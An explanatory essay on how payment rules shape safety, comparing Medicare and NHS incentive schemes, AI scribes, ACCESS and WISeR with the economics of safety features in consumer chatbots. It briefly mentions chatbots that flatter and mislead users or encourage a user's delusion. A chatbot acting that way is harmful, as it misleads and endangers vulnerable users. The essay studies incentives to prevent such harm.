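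Subscription businesses watch use closely. Netflix, which earned most of its income from subscriptions, told shareholders in April 2024 that time spent watching was its best proxy for customer satisfaction. OpenAI also reportedly had a goal of more daily users when ChatGPT carried no ads. But it is less clear how much use causes renewal, since people who like a product both use it more and keep paying for it. A feature that ends a few harmful late-night conversations could reduce use without making anyone like the product less.

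Flat fees also change which users a company wants to keep. Under advertising, the heaviest users are the most valuable, but under a $3.00 flat fee, a subscriber who uses $4.00 of computing a month loses the company $1.00, so the company gains by getting that person to use the chatbot less. In the research by OpenAI and MIT, heavy users had the worst outcomes on average, so this incentive would apply to many of the people who most need protection.

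A deployer's equivalent of undertreatment is saving on computing, which it might do by sending difficult questions to a cheaper model or cutting back on reasoning. A second check of each answer that added 5% to computing would cost the hypothetical company $50,000 a month and bring in no revenue. Blue Cross could tie payment to quality because it negotiated the contract, but an individual subscriber can't negotiate terms and often can't tell that an answer came from a weaker model.

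### Why consumer products rely on advertising

If flat fees make some safety features profitable, a chatbot company could in principle stop selling ads and charge every user. The 2026 Facebook experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues helps explain why few consumer companies do this. In the experiment, 1,810 American users installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for six weeks. The extension then hid most ads for a randomly chosen group.

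Hiding 82% of the ads raised the time people spent on Facebook by only 6%, and the effect was no larger after 19 weeks. It also did not change how much people wanted to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks. Although users barely react to ads, many leave when asked to pay. In simulations based on the results, a subscription-only Facebook made about as much profit as an ad-funded one but had fewer users, who benefited less overall. When users could choose between the two versions, around 17% picked the paid one without ads, and the overall outcome hardly changed.

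Targeting matters to users as well as advertisers. For another group, the extension replaced each person's ads with ads meant for someone else, and these people spent 13% less time on the site in the long run.

The simulations hold content quality constant, as the researchers acknowledge. They leave out any harm from designing a product to attract more use, which is the reason for considering subscriptions here. If that harm were large, the comparison would shift towards subscriptions. The comparison still explains why a company looking only at its own accounts has little reason to switch. Chatbots may also differ from Facebook, since each conversation costs more to serve than a page of posts and people already pay for some chatbots.

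Offering a paid version alongside a free one does not solve the problem either. If 17% of the hypothetical chatbot's users paid a flat $3.00 and the rest saw ads, the safety feature would save $5,100 a month on subscribers, lose $49,800 on the other users and cost $10,000 to run, leaving the company $54,700 a month worse off. At least 78% of users would have to subscribe for the feature to pay for itself, but only about 4% of ChatGPT's users subscribed in late 2025.

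The experiment also suggests a cheaper way to recover the loss. If a safety feature cut the time users spend by 3%, showing about 3.5% more ads per minute would restore ad revenue, as long as ad prices held and users minded the extra ads as little as those on Facebook. A platform that already shows its most profitable number of ads would gain nothing from adding more. ChatGPT's ads are recent, so it may still have room for more, though the burden of the safety feature would then fall on users, who would see more ads.

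### Sharing savings with an AI deployer

Shared savings could work without changing how users pay. The original chatbot's feature prevents 20 serious harms a month. If each harm would cost other people $20,000, the feature saves them $400,000 a month, and 17.5% of that would cover the company's $70,000 shortfall. At Medicare's lowest shared-savings rate of 40%, the company would receive $160,000, which is $90,000 more than its shortfall, and everyone else would keep $240,000.

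A payer can share only the savings it receives. If it saves less than $3,500 per harm prevented, it cannot fund the feature even by handing over all of its savings. A health insurer could save that much, because it pays for the hospital stay. An employer might too, if it covers its workers' medical costs and loses their labour while they are ill. A school that buys a chatbot for its pupils probably wouldn't, because families and insurers bear most of the cost of a pupil's breakdown.

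Each payer also covers only some of the users. Suppose an insurer buys access for half of the million users and pays by the message, so that the company's margin on them depends on how much they use it. The insurer would save $200,000 a month from the 10 harms avoided among its members. Covering the company's whole $70,000 shortfall would take 35% of that saving, and the other users would get the protection free. If the company switched the feature on only for the insurer's members, the shortfall would be $40,000 ($30,000 in lost margin plus the $10,000 running cost), or 20% of the insurer's saving.

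An organisation able to negotiate such a deal could also ask for a flat fee. At $1.00 of computing per member, the feature would then save the company $15,000 a month and cost $10,000, leaving no shortfall to cover. The company would also have less reason to keep members talking, because the insurer decides whether to renew and gains from fewer harms. Shared savings would be more useful for measures such as second checks, which a flat fee discourages because they add to computing costs.

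Ad-funded users are harder to reach because no organisation buys access for them. Their health insurers could still offer the company a share of savings, though many people would object to paying a company to stop causing harm. Measuring savings against the company's own past would strengthen that objection, because companies whose chatbots had done the most harm could earn the most by improving.

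Measurement may be the biggest obstacle. Medicare can share savings without knowing why any particular patient stayed healthy, because it compares total spending on large groups, and hospital care makes up much of that total. Harm from a chatbot accounts for a tiny part of an insurer's spending. If the insurer gave the feature to a random half of its 500,000 members for six months, it would prevent about 30 serious harms. But if each half would ordinarily have 600 psychiatric admissions in that time, the two totals would often differ by 35 or more by chance. So the insurer would have to count harms by reviewing the deployer's records of individual conversations.

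## Bonuses and subsidies for safety measures

An insurer has to measure savings before it can share them with a hospital or a chatbot company. It is often easier to count good practices, such as giving a pneumonia patient antibiotics on time, and pay-for-performance rewards these directly. It adds a bonus without changing the basic unit of payment, so the bonus has to exceed whatever a fee-for-service hospital loses by preventing harm.

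The hypothetical hospital with the $17,000 shortfall would have about $2 million in revenue after its infections fell. If Medicare paid 45% of that, a 1% bonus on Medicare's share would bring in about $9,000, and a 2% bonus would bring in about $18,000, barely enough to cover the shortfall.

### The Premier demonstration

In 2003 Medicare began testing bonuses of that size in a scheme run with Premier, the hospital company. The 252 participating hospitals reported 33 measures covering heart attacks, pneumonia, hip replacements and similar cases, according to The Incidental Economist's *Pay for performance fail*. The top tenth of hospitals for each condition earned a 2% bonus and the next tenth earned 1%. Under CMS's published terms, the 2% applied only to payments for patients with that condition, so a hospital with $1.2 million in heart-failure payments could earn at most $24,000 for them.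 The readmissions penalty in the earlier example cost a hospital of that size ten times as much.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Results of CMS’ Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration Suggest Benefits* reports that Medicare paid $48 million in the demonstration's first five years, or about $38,000 per hospital per year. Hospitals that won payments raised their quality scores by an average of 18.3 percentage points, and hospitals that won nothing also improved.

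Jha and colleagues (2012) tested whether the bonuses reduced deaths, using Medicare records of more than 6 million patients to compare the Premier hospitals with 3,363 others that published their results but could not earn bonuses. HealthDay's *Pay for performance does not improve mortality rates* reports that at the start, 12.33% of patients at Premier hospitals and 12.40% at the others died within 30 days. After six years the rates were 11.82% and 11.74%. The bonuses made no difference even for heart attacks and bypass surgery, where survival counted towards the score.

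The Premier hospitals had volunteered, and Irshad, Janko and Koshy (2013), in *Testing the Incentive Power of Pay for Performance*, note that 90% of them were private nonprofits, against 61% of the others. Volunteers for a quality contest were probably keener than most, which makes their failure to outperform the other hospitals more telling. Arnold Epstein, the study's senior author, blamed the design, saying in Harvard School of Public Health's *With Pay-for-Performance Expanding Across U.S. Under Affordable Care Act* (2012) that the incentives were small and that patient outcomes were not the main focus.

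The size of the payments can't be the whole explanation. *Combined impact of Medicare’s hospital pay for performance programs* examined three later programmes with much more money at stake, including the readmissions penalties, and found no consistent improvement. A bonus scheme for hospitals in north-west England did better at first. *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* cites a fall of 0.88 percentage points in the death rate among the targeted patients over its first 18 months, but Kristensen and colleagues (2014) later found that this gain did not last.

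### Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework

From April 2004, Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) determined 20% to 25% of a family doctor practice's income, according to *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025). *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, by Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, describes how the payments worked. The scheme had 146 indicators, such as the share of diabetic patients with controlled blood pressure. For most clinical indicators, a practice began earning points once it met the target for 40% of its patients, and earned more as that share rose, up to an upper limit. In 2007 a point was worth £125 to an average practice, and the maximum of 1,000 points came to about £31,000 per doctor.

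Ho and colleagues combined the results of 11 studies. The table gives the median gap, in percentage points, between recorded quality and the level expected from the earlier trend.

| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment introduced | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Never paid for | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Payment withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |

Care was already improving before 2004, and by the third year the typical paid indicator was only slightly above its earlier trend. Some indicators were also close to 100% and had little room to rise. Deaths from the conditions the scheme covered did not fall faster than in comparable countries. Admissions that good primary care can prevent fell relative to other admissions, by 7.7% in the third year, but other programmes were also targeting them.

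The figures for unpaid care come from Doran and colleagues, who followed 148 English practices. By the third year, unpaid checks, such as measuring cholesterol in patients with high blood pressure, were 5.6% below the predicted level. Unpaid prescribing indicators also fell below trend. Most of these concerned patient safety, such as not giving a migraine drug to people with angina. Doran and colleagues suspect that rewarding recommended care drew attention away from avoiding harmful care. They had no comparison group because the payments began across the whole country at once, so unpaid care might have fallen below trend for other reasons.

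Scotland abolished the scheme in 2016 while England kept it, so comparing the two countries provides a better test. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, tracked 16 indicators in both. Three years after abolition, recorded care plans for people with serious mental illness had fallen in Scotland by 40.2 percentage points relative to England, foot checks for diabetic patients by 22.8 points, and blood-pressure control in patients with hypertension by 13.7 points.

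Some of that was a change in record-keeping, because the scheme counted a missing blood-pressure reading as a failure. A doctor who stopped writing readings down would look worse without treating anyone differently. Flu vaccination rates, which record-keeping affects less, showed no clear difference. Doctors also gamed the readings while the payments lasted. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that blood pressures counted for payment were lower than those recorded at other times of year, and were right at the target.

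### Paying for the task that can be measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why work that earns no bonus might suffer. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. Even without a bonus, the worker makes some effort out of pride or habit, and cares about total effort rather than how it is divided.

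On a fixed wage, this worker has no reason to favour either task and will divide the time as the employer asks. Once the employer pays a bonus on the measurable task, an hour on that task earns more than an hour on the other, so the worker puts all their effort into it. If the employer needs both tasks done, the best bonus is zero, even when the measurement is perfect. One of the paper's examples is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and neglects their curiosity and creative thinking.

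The conclusion depends on the two tasks competing for the same time. If work on one makes the other easier, a bonus for one can help both. Ho and colleagues found some signs of this in Britain, where paying doctors to give stop-smoking advice to certain patients also increased the advice given to other patients.

Now suppose a health ministry pays the hypothetical chatbot company $1 each time it shows a crisis message, a short text with a helpline number. The ministry can count messages but not people kept safe. The company shows 70,000 messages a month, many of them to users who only mentioned a bad day, and collects $70,000. This equals the shortfall on the feature that interrupts harmful conversations, but the company still has no reason to adopt the feature, because it gets the fee either way and still saves $70,000 by leaving the feature out. The fee slightly increases the shortfall,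 because a conversation that ends early gives the company fewer chances to show a message.

The fee could also make users less safe. Suppose the company has ten safety engineers, five working on crisis messages and five on how the model behaves in long conversations. If the company earns another $5,000 a month for each engineer it moves to crisis messages, it has a reason to move the other five. If their old work prevented ten serious harms a month and the extra messages prevent three, seven more serious harms occur each month, even though the ministry's figures improve.

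A payer can reduce the problem by paying for several things at once, but each payment has to be in proportion to the value of what it pays for. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain*, a study of the British scheme, found no association between the size of a payment and the health benefit expected from the work.

### A new fee for shared care of depression

Some useful care loses money because no payer has a fee for it. In collaborative care for depression, a care manager keeps in touch with the patient, a psychiatrist advises the family doctor, and the team tracks symptoms in a shared register. Patients did better in trials, but clinics struggled to run it outside them, partly because they could not bill for much of the work, as *Implementation of collaborative care for depressive disorder treatment among accountable care organizations* explains.

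Medicare introduced fees for it in January 2017. Payments for this and a simpler version of the service rose from about $626,000 in 2017 to $7.4 million in 2018. But Urato and Ogbuefi (2021), in *Uptake of Medicare Behavioral Health Integration Billing Codes in 2017 and 2018*, found that less than 0.1% of Medicare patients with a mental-health condition and a primary-care provider received care through the new codes in those two years. Medicare also denied 32% of the claims in 2018.

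According to Axios' *Insurers warm to behavioral health in primary care* (2025), about 1,650 commercially insured people received collaborative care in 2018 and nearly 36,600 in 2023. Shatterproof's *Psychiatric Collaborative Care Model (CoCM)* (2026) reports a 2024 rate of 317 per 100,000 commercially insured patients with a mental-health or substance-use diagnosis, or about 0.3%, compared with 1.3% in Arizona. Shatterproof attributes low use among patients of all insurers to missing or restrictive Medicaid payment.

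One payer's rules could affect other payers' patients. If a care manager costs a clinic $81,000 a year and the fee is $150 per patient per month, the clinic needs 45 enrolled patients to cover the salary. If only a third of its suitable patients have an insurer that pays, it needs 135 suitable patients to reach 45, and many small clinics won't have that many.

An AI company would face the same difficulty with a fee for a safety measure such as having a trained person review risky conversations. It would have to hire the reviewers before it knew how many of its users had a payer that would cover the fee.

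### A model in which business customers bear the harm

Bonuses and fees are needed only where the market doesn't reward safety on its own. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market that does, at least in part, in which one developer sells access to its model to several competing deployers. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. When that happens, the agencies, rather than the developer, lose reputation or pay penalties.

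The developer first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each deployer over the access fee. Each deployer can add safety training of its own, and finally they all compete for customers. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

unit cost = a + b ÷ (safety data)^β

Here *a* covers production and the accidents that no amount of training would remove, *b* measures how much the avoidable accidents cost the deployer, and *β* is how quickly extra training data reduces them. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the avoidable part. A deployer that does its own training aims for

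safety data = (β × b × A ÷ price of data)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

where *A* is how strongly its profit responds to its own unit cost.

Competition enters through A. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can undercut its rivals and take some of their customers. Most of that gain comes at the rivals' expense, so each deployer trains more than is best for the industry as a whole. With five deployers, β = 0.5 and products halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas give about 76% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

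That comparison is with a group of firms acting together, so it doesn't mean that more competitors always make products safer. Going from two deployers to five, with the other numbers unchanged, cuts each one's safety data by about 22%, because each sells less and so gains less from a lower unit cost.

The developer profits from safety because deployers will pay more for a model that costs them less in accidents. But the developer may still invest too little in safety. Suppose extra training would cost it $100,000 and save each of five deployers $30,000, or $150,000 in total. If bargaining gives the developer half of those savings, it collects $75,000 and skips the training. All five deployers would be better off if each paid more, but they negotiate separately.

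The developer also does more safety training when it sells usage at cost and adds a fixed fee than when it earns its profit on each token. In the five-deployer example, each dollar of profit the developer makes on tokens costs the deployer about $1.17, because the deployer's higher unit cost also loses it sales to rivals. The two companies therefore have less profit to share.

Tsoy then compares ways a regulator could raise safety.

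| Intervention | Effect on safety in the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the deployers' products against a minimum | Rises if the minimum exceeds what they already do | Deployers may drop the AI if the minimum is too strict |
| Audit the developer's model | Rises only if the developer's training alone exceeds the deployers' target | The developer may leave the market |
| Raise fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits may slow adoption |
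| Subsidise deployers' training | Rises if they do any | Needs public money |
| Subsidise the developer's training | Rises if deployers do none of their own | Needs public money |

When the developer does more safety training, deployers cut back their own by the same effective amount, so a modest requirement on the developer shifts work away from deployers without making the final product safer. Fines and subsidies can have the same effect. When β is 0.5, either making avoidable accidents 25% more expensive or paying a fifth of deployers' data costs gives about 16% more safety data and 7% fewer avoidable accidents.

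These results assume perfect enforcement, and Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks. The model is not based on data, so its percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

### When the users don't see the harm

The model fits a support agent that pays out wrong refunds, because the business finds the losses in its own accounts. Two of the model's assumptions don't hold for a consumer chatbot.

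The first is that the deployer bears the cost of accidents. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusion and nobody connects the two, *b* is close to zero, and so is the amount of safety data the formula gives. Tsoy's appendix adds harm to consumers, but only when calculating how much safety would be best for society, so the companies' own choices don't change. In its model, safer products are cheaper to run, so companies sell more of them, and the extra sales bring more of the accidents that training can't prevent. If the harm from those accidents is large, counting it can lower the ideal amount of safety training.

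The second assumption is that safety training never makes the product less useful. Tsoy argues that a company minimising its costs has already balanced safety and usefulness, which is plausible for a booking assistant. The assumption fails for flattery, because people in experiments preferred the model that misled them.

Competition may then discourage safety measures, because users notice a colder chatbot sooner than a safer one. Unlike a cautious agency in the travel market, which takes customers from its rivals, a cautious chatbot company may lose users to them. OpenAI's managers reportedly treated the loss of appeal as urgent while Google's Gemini was gaining users.

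### Purchasing rules

A large customer can put pressure on a chatbot company when individual users don't. Suppose a government department buys only from companies that run the safety feature for everyone. If the department accounts for 35,000 of the hypothetical company's million users, refusing would cost the company 35,000 × $2.00 = $70,000, exactly the shortfall. A buyer with more users than that makes the feature worthwhile. This costs the public nothing, though it leaves fewer suppliers to choose from.

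A rule that covers only the buyer's own users is easier to meet. For a buyer with 100,000 users, the feature would cost the company $6,000 in lost use and $10,000 to run, which the buyer could cover by paying 16 cents more per user. The company's other 900,000 users would not benefit. School systems and public employers might accept that, since their duty is to their own pupils and staff.

Either rule has to define the feature. If it only requires software that "detects harmful conversations", the company can set the detector to trigger rarely. A buyer would do better to run its own simulated conversations and change them regularly, so that the company can't tune its software to pass them. Ho and colleagues similarly recommend independent measurement for doctors, instead of the data that providers report to get paid.

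### Subsidies

A subsidy like the one in Tsoy's model, which lowers the price of safety work, would do little for the hypothetical company. Running the feature accounts for only $10,000 of its $70,000 monthly shortfall. If the government paid that $10,000, the company would still lose $60,000 a month in usage revenue.

A subsidy could instead cover the whole $70,000, or 7 cents per user per month. But the government would have to know how much use the company loses, and the company runs the tests that measure this. If it claimed a 5% drop instead of 3%, it would receive $110,000 and keep $40,000 as profit. It could also weaken the feature after agreeing to the subsidy. A version that cut use by only 1% would cost the company $30,000, again leaving $40,000 as profit.

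The subsidy would have to last as long as the feature. British doctors' recorded care declined when the payments stopped, and a chatbot company could switch off a feature much faster than a clinic changes its habits. Temporary funding is better suited to one-off costs, such as building a detector that costs little to run and hardly affects use.

Tsoy suggests that taxes on the same companies could pay for part of a subsidy. If a regulator charged every chatbot company 8 cents per user per month and refunded the charge to those that ran the feature, the hypothetical company would lose $80,000 a month by refusing and $70,000 by adopting. It would therefore adopt, and the government would not have to fund a subsidy. The loss from adopting might be smaller than $70,000, because part of the 3% fall in use presumably comes from people moving to less cautious chatbots, and a charge on every company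 would leave fewer of those.

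## Payment for AI used in medical care

Unlike the invented chatbot company, a clinic that uses AI to treat patients has a payer like Medicare, so clinics already show how payment rules affect deployers of AI.

Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 people with high blood pressure. Each patient visits four times a year, and each visit brings in $100 and costs the clinic $60. The clinic can buy either of two AI tools for $20,000 a year. One writes up visits so thoroughly that the clinic can bill an average of $106 for each. The other reads the blood pressures that patients measure at home and adjusts their medicines, so they need only two visits a year.

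| Yearly change | Note-taking tool | Blood-pressure tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's revenue | +$24,000 | −$200,000 |
| Clinic's variable costs | $0 | −$120,000 |
| Cost of the tool | +$20,000 | +$20,000 |
| Clinic's profit | +$4,000 | −$100,000 |

The payer spends $24,000 more in the first case and $200,000 less in the second. If the clinic has a waiting list, it can fill the freed appointments and lose only the $20,000, but then the payer's bill doesn't fall.

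AEI's *AI's Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* (2025) concludes that, in general, providers are more likely to use AI to justify more care than to remove unnecessary care, because removing it would reduce their income.

### Note-taking tools and higher bills

AI scribes record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the medical note. American doctors bill office visits at different levels of complexity, and the note has to support the level billed. Advisory Board (2026) lists three ways a scribe can raise income: fuller notes justify a higher level, the software suggests billing codes the doctor would have left out, and the time saved allows more visits.

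*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) from January 2023 to April 2025 and compared changes in billing between the 698 who adopted an AI scribe and the rest. It measured billing in relative value units, the points that Medicare assigns to each service and converts into dollars. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week, a rise of 5.8% according to UCSF, and saw 0.8 more patients a week. The extra units are worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates.

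Most of this gain probably came from extra visits. Billing per visit rose by only 0.04 units, and the data contain at most about ten visits per physician per week, so higher billing per visit explains perhaps 0.4 of the 1.81 units. The physicians also chose whether and when to start, and those who expected to benefit may have started first.

A study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres had similar results. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that the 1,809 who adopted AI scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. mHealth Spot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month* reports that adopters also saw 1.7% more patients a week. UCSF was one of the five centres, so the two studies are not fully independent.

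Weaker evidence suggests larger effects on coding. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite an 11% rise in work units and a 14% rise in recorded diagnoses that raise insurers' payments at Riverside Health in Virginia, but the scribe's seller published those figures. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that visits shifted towards higher billing levels at six large health systems between 2018 and 2024. UCSF began offering scribes in August 2023, and if the six systems started at about the same time, much of that shift happened before they had the tools.

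### Whether higher coding is more accurate coding

Trilliant Health thinks better documentation is the likely explanation for higher billing. Dai and colleagues agree that higher billing need not mean false billing, because busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions or understate how hard a decision was. Caroline Pearson, who directs PHTI, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers all concede in private that AI scribes raise coding intensity. That does not establish whether the new codes are correct.

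Even if doctors used to under-record, the payer's bill rises, because insurers set their prices on the basis of under-recorded visits and more complete notes now bring in more money for the same care. Insurers have begun to push back. In October 2025, Cigna started lowering many high-level claims by one level unless the notes clearly support them. Dai and colleagues expect such measures to erode the gains, leaving doctors who never bought a scribe with lower rates. Similarly, Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that older Americans can choose instead of traditional Medicare, receive more for members with more recorded diagnoses, and Medicare already reduces its payments to offset heavier coding.

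Holmgren and colleagues found no rise in the share of claims that insurers refused. This is weak evidence that the claims were accurate, because insurers judge a claim largely by the note, which the AI scribe drafts. A better test is whether patients with new diagnoses get treatment for them. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* describes a maternity analysis in which many patients coded with one diagnosis never had a transfusion or other appropriate treatment. The mismatch contributed to about $22 million of extra spending in 2023 and 2024. Dai and colleagues also propose random audits that compare the recording of a visit with the signed note, which would directly catch complexity invented in the note.

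### Two proposals for paying

In May 2026 PHTI brought together leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms, universities and federal agencies to discuss how to pay for clinical AI. They concluded that existing payment methods would fail in different ways. Fee-for-service would raise spending, because software can deliver more billable care for little more than the cost of computing. Performance-based payment and fixed payments per patient create better incentives but reward adoption too weakly.

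The group gave several reasons for the weak reward:

- A clinic has contracts with many payers and can't redesign its work for the few patients whose payer rewards efficiency.
- It pays for licences, retraining and new routines before it sees any return, and other organisations often share that return.
- When a patient's health improves after several treatments, nobody can say how much one AI tool contributed.

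Most of this is the opinion of people in the business, some of whom sell AI or invest in it. The strongest evidence in the report is a survey of 276 organisations with accountable care contracts. Only a third had adopted digital tools for opioid addiction, a common chronic condition. These organisations stood to keep part of any savings, so lost revenue was probably not the only obstacle. A former executive of one told the workshop that clinicians resisted changing how they worked.

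PHTI wants payers to tie payment to results, withhold part of it until the results arrive, and start with generous rates that fall as the technology spreads. It acknowledges that a low rate protects the payer but may lead providers to avoid the tool or use it only for profitable patients.

Amol Navathe, a former vice chair of MedPAC, compares AI with prescription drugs in an interview with Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Both cost a lot to develop and little to produce. Drug makers charge what the market will bear, and payers restrain use by making patients pay part of the price. AI is harder to price because it keeps changing after approval, so Navathe wants regulators to require proof that a product meaningfully improves care.

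Medicare's current rules do little of this. Medicare makes temporary extra payments for new hospital technology only if the technology adds substantial cost, which gives developers a reason to set high prices. It can also limit coverage of an unproven service to patients in approved studies, but it rarely does because the process is slow and complicated. Navathe thinks Congress may have to give Medicare new powers.

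A standard of benefit would keep useless products out, but it wouldn't control how often clinics used the good ones. If Medicare paid $50 each time an approved tool screened a patient, a clinic would still earn more by screening people who didn't need it. PHTI's withheld payments address overuse more directly where the result can be measured.

### ACCESS: paying for controlled blood pressure

Medicare is now trying this approach through ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), which began on 5 July 2026 and will run for ten years. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, any organisation enrolled as a provider in Medicare's outpatient programme can apply if it appoints a physician to oversee care, and patients in traditional Medicare can sign up directly. A technology company can therefore take part if it enrols. Participants don't have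 to use AI, but the payment rates are low enough to favour it. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* lists the maximum yearly payment per patient until the end of 2027.

| Conditions | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, or two of: abnormal cholesterol, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Diabetes, kidney disease, or heart and artery disease | $420 | $210 |
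| Chronic muscle and joint pain | $180 | none |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

Medicare pays 80% of these sums, and the patient owes the rest unless the organisation waives it. Medicare pays half of its share in monthly instalments and holds back the other half until it has the results. A patient with high blood pressure counts as a success if the upper reading ends below 130 or falls by at least 15 points, and if the patient meets every other required target, such as the one for weight.

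An organisation earns the full payment if at least half of its patients succeed, and proportionally less if fewer do. In an example from Milliman, an actuarial firm, a 30% success rate earns 60% of the payment. For 1,000 first-year patients at $360 each, Medicare's share is at most $288,000, so 300 successes would bring in $172,800. Each additional success adds $576 until the organisation reaches 500, and nothing after that. The formula gives an organisation that expects to pass the threshold no incentive to work on its hardest patients, though CMS will publish each organisation's results and plans to raise the threshold over time.

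Regression to the mean will also produce some successes without any help, since people often enrol when their blood pressure is unusually high.

ACCESS suits new companies better than clinics. The example clinic makes $160 a year on each patient from four visits. If it joined ACCESS with the blood-pressure tool and two visits, it would make up to $220 in the first year but $40 in each later year. It could not bill Medicare separately for anything else it did for those patients while they were enrolled. A company that spent $50 a year per patient, mostly on software, would make up to $310 in the first year and $130 in each later year. PHTI expects ACCESS to speed up AI adoption mainly among companies outside the traditional system. More than 150 organisations were taking part at the launch.

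CMS has given ordinary doctors some reason to cooperate. A doctor who reviews an ACCESS organisation's updates can bill about $30 per review, up to about $100 a year per patient for each group of conditions. The yearly maximum is slightly more than the $80 margin the clinic would lose on two visits, before counting the doctor's time. CMS also expects to leave ACCESS payments out of accountable care organisations' spending calculations until 2028, so until then these organisations can refer patients without the payments reducing their bonuses.

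### When a referral costs the deployer money

The rules have a problem similar to paying nothing when a support agent hands a risky case to a person. CMS doesn't want to pay twice for the same care, so it cuts an organisation's payment if more than 10% of its patients start certain treatments elsewhere for the same condition. For depression and anxiety, these include a diagnostic evaluation by a psychiatrist.

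Suppose a company treats 1,000 people with depression, mostly through a chatbot, and would otherwise earn Medicare's full share, which is $144,000. If 150 of them have a psychiatric evaluation elsewhere, which counts as substitute care, then 85% have had no substitute care. Under the formula Milliman describes, the company receives 85/90 of the payment and loses $8,000. Each evaluation after the hundredth costs the company $160, more than the $144 Medicare pays for a patient's whole year.

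The 10% allowance will cover many necessary referrals, and a company that neglects very ill patients will also miss some of its targets. But a company near the limit would save money by making its chatbot slower to suggest a psychiatrist. CMS could avoid this by exempting referrals for defined warning signs, such as suicidal thoughts, and checking a sample of those referrals.

### WISeR: a share of what Medicare doesn't spend

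Under Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed advance approval since 1 January 2026 for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that each company earns a percentage of the savings, which Medicare calculates from requests that did not lead to a paid claim. Medicare instead reimburses its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews.

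The argument for the model is that fee-for-service pays doctors for procedures whether or not patients need them. But a reviewer can mistakenly approve a useless procedure or refuse a necessary one, and payment under the model is higher when the reviewer refuses the necessary one.

If a procedure costs $1,000 and the company keeps 20% of the savings, it earns $200 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. CMS takes the payment back if the patient wins an appeal. But if only one in ten wrongly refused patients wins an appeal, the company still earns an average of $180 per wrongful refusal. To eliminate that gain, CMS would have to charge $1,800 for each overturned refusal, on top of taking back the $200. Medicare's 2008 rule on hospital-acquired conditions had the same weakness.

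CMS also requires a human clinician to review every refusal, and it pays less to companies with poor quality scores. These safeguards may be enough to offset the incentive, depending on the size of the deductions and how independent the clinicians are. In *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024) had already warned that paying AI companies from savings could lead them to override doctors and refuse care.

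The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records of Medicare's AI prior authorization programme. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and refusals and reports of harm to patients. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) cites 5,944 refusals and a wait of 83 days. The number of refusals alone can't show whether the companies refused too much, because some of those procedures were presumably the waste the programme exists to stop.

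CMS's letters to the companies, which Hanson quotes, mostly concern delay. In February the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, though its agreement allowed three. The Ohio contractor's website, due to open on 5 January, was still not working on 5 February, its extended deadline. CMS questioned the pattern of refusals only in its letter to the Washington contractor. In an April survey, 16 Washington hospitals said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two.

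The companies that replied blamed a rushed start, and the letters partly support them, since a company gains nothing obvious from a broken website. But delays harm patients and don't necessarily cost the company money. If a patient gives up waiting, no claim is paid, and under the published description the company might collect a share of that saving too.

Congress may end WISeR before anyone evaluates it. A House committee voted in June to bar its funding, but the Senate declined in July to take up a repeal. The current spending law, which keeps the programme running, expires on 11 December.

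### What the evaluations can measure

ACCESS has produced no results yet. In late November, Medicare was still mailing patients letters about it, according to the pharmacists' association NCPA (*CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS*, 2026). Organisations can submit final scores for pain and depression from January 2027, but the last results for the first patients are not due until early September. CMS will add lung disease, addiction and smoking cessation to the model in 2027 (Vaidya, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, 2026).

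The evaluation of ACCESS will be unusually strong because it will include a control group. McDermott+'s *ACCESS arrives* explains that CMS will initially assign one in ten patients who try to enrol to this group, which can't join for 12 months. Comparing them with enrolled patients should show whether ACCESS changes Medicare's total spending and hospital admissions, and would identify organisations whose patients would have improved anyway.

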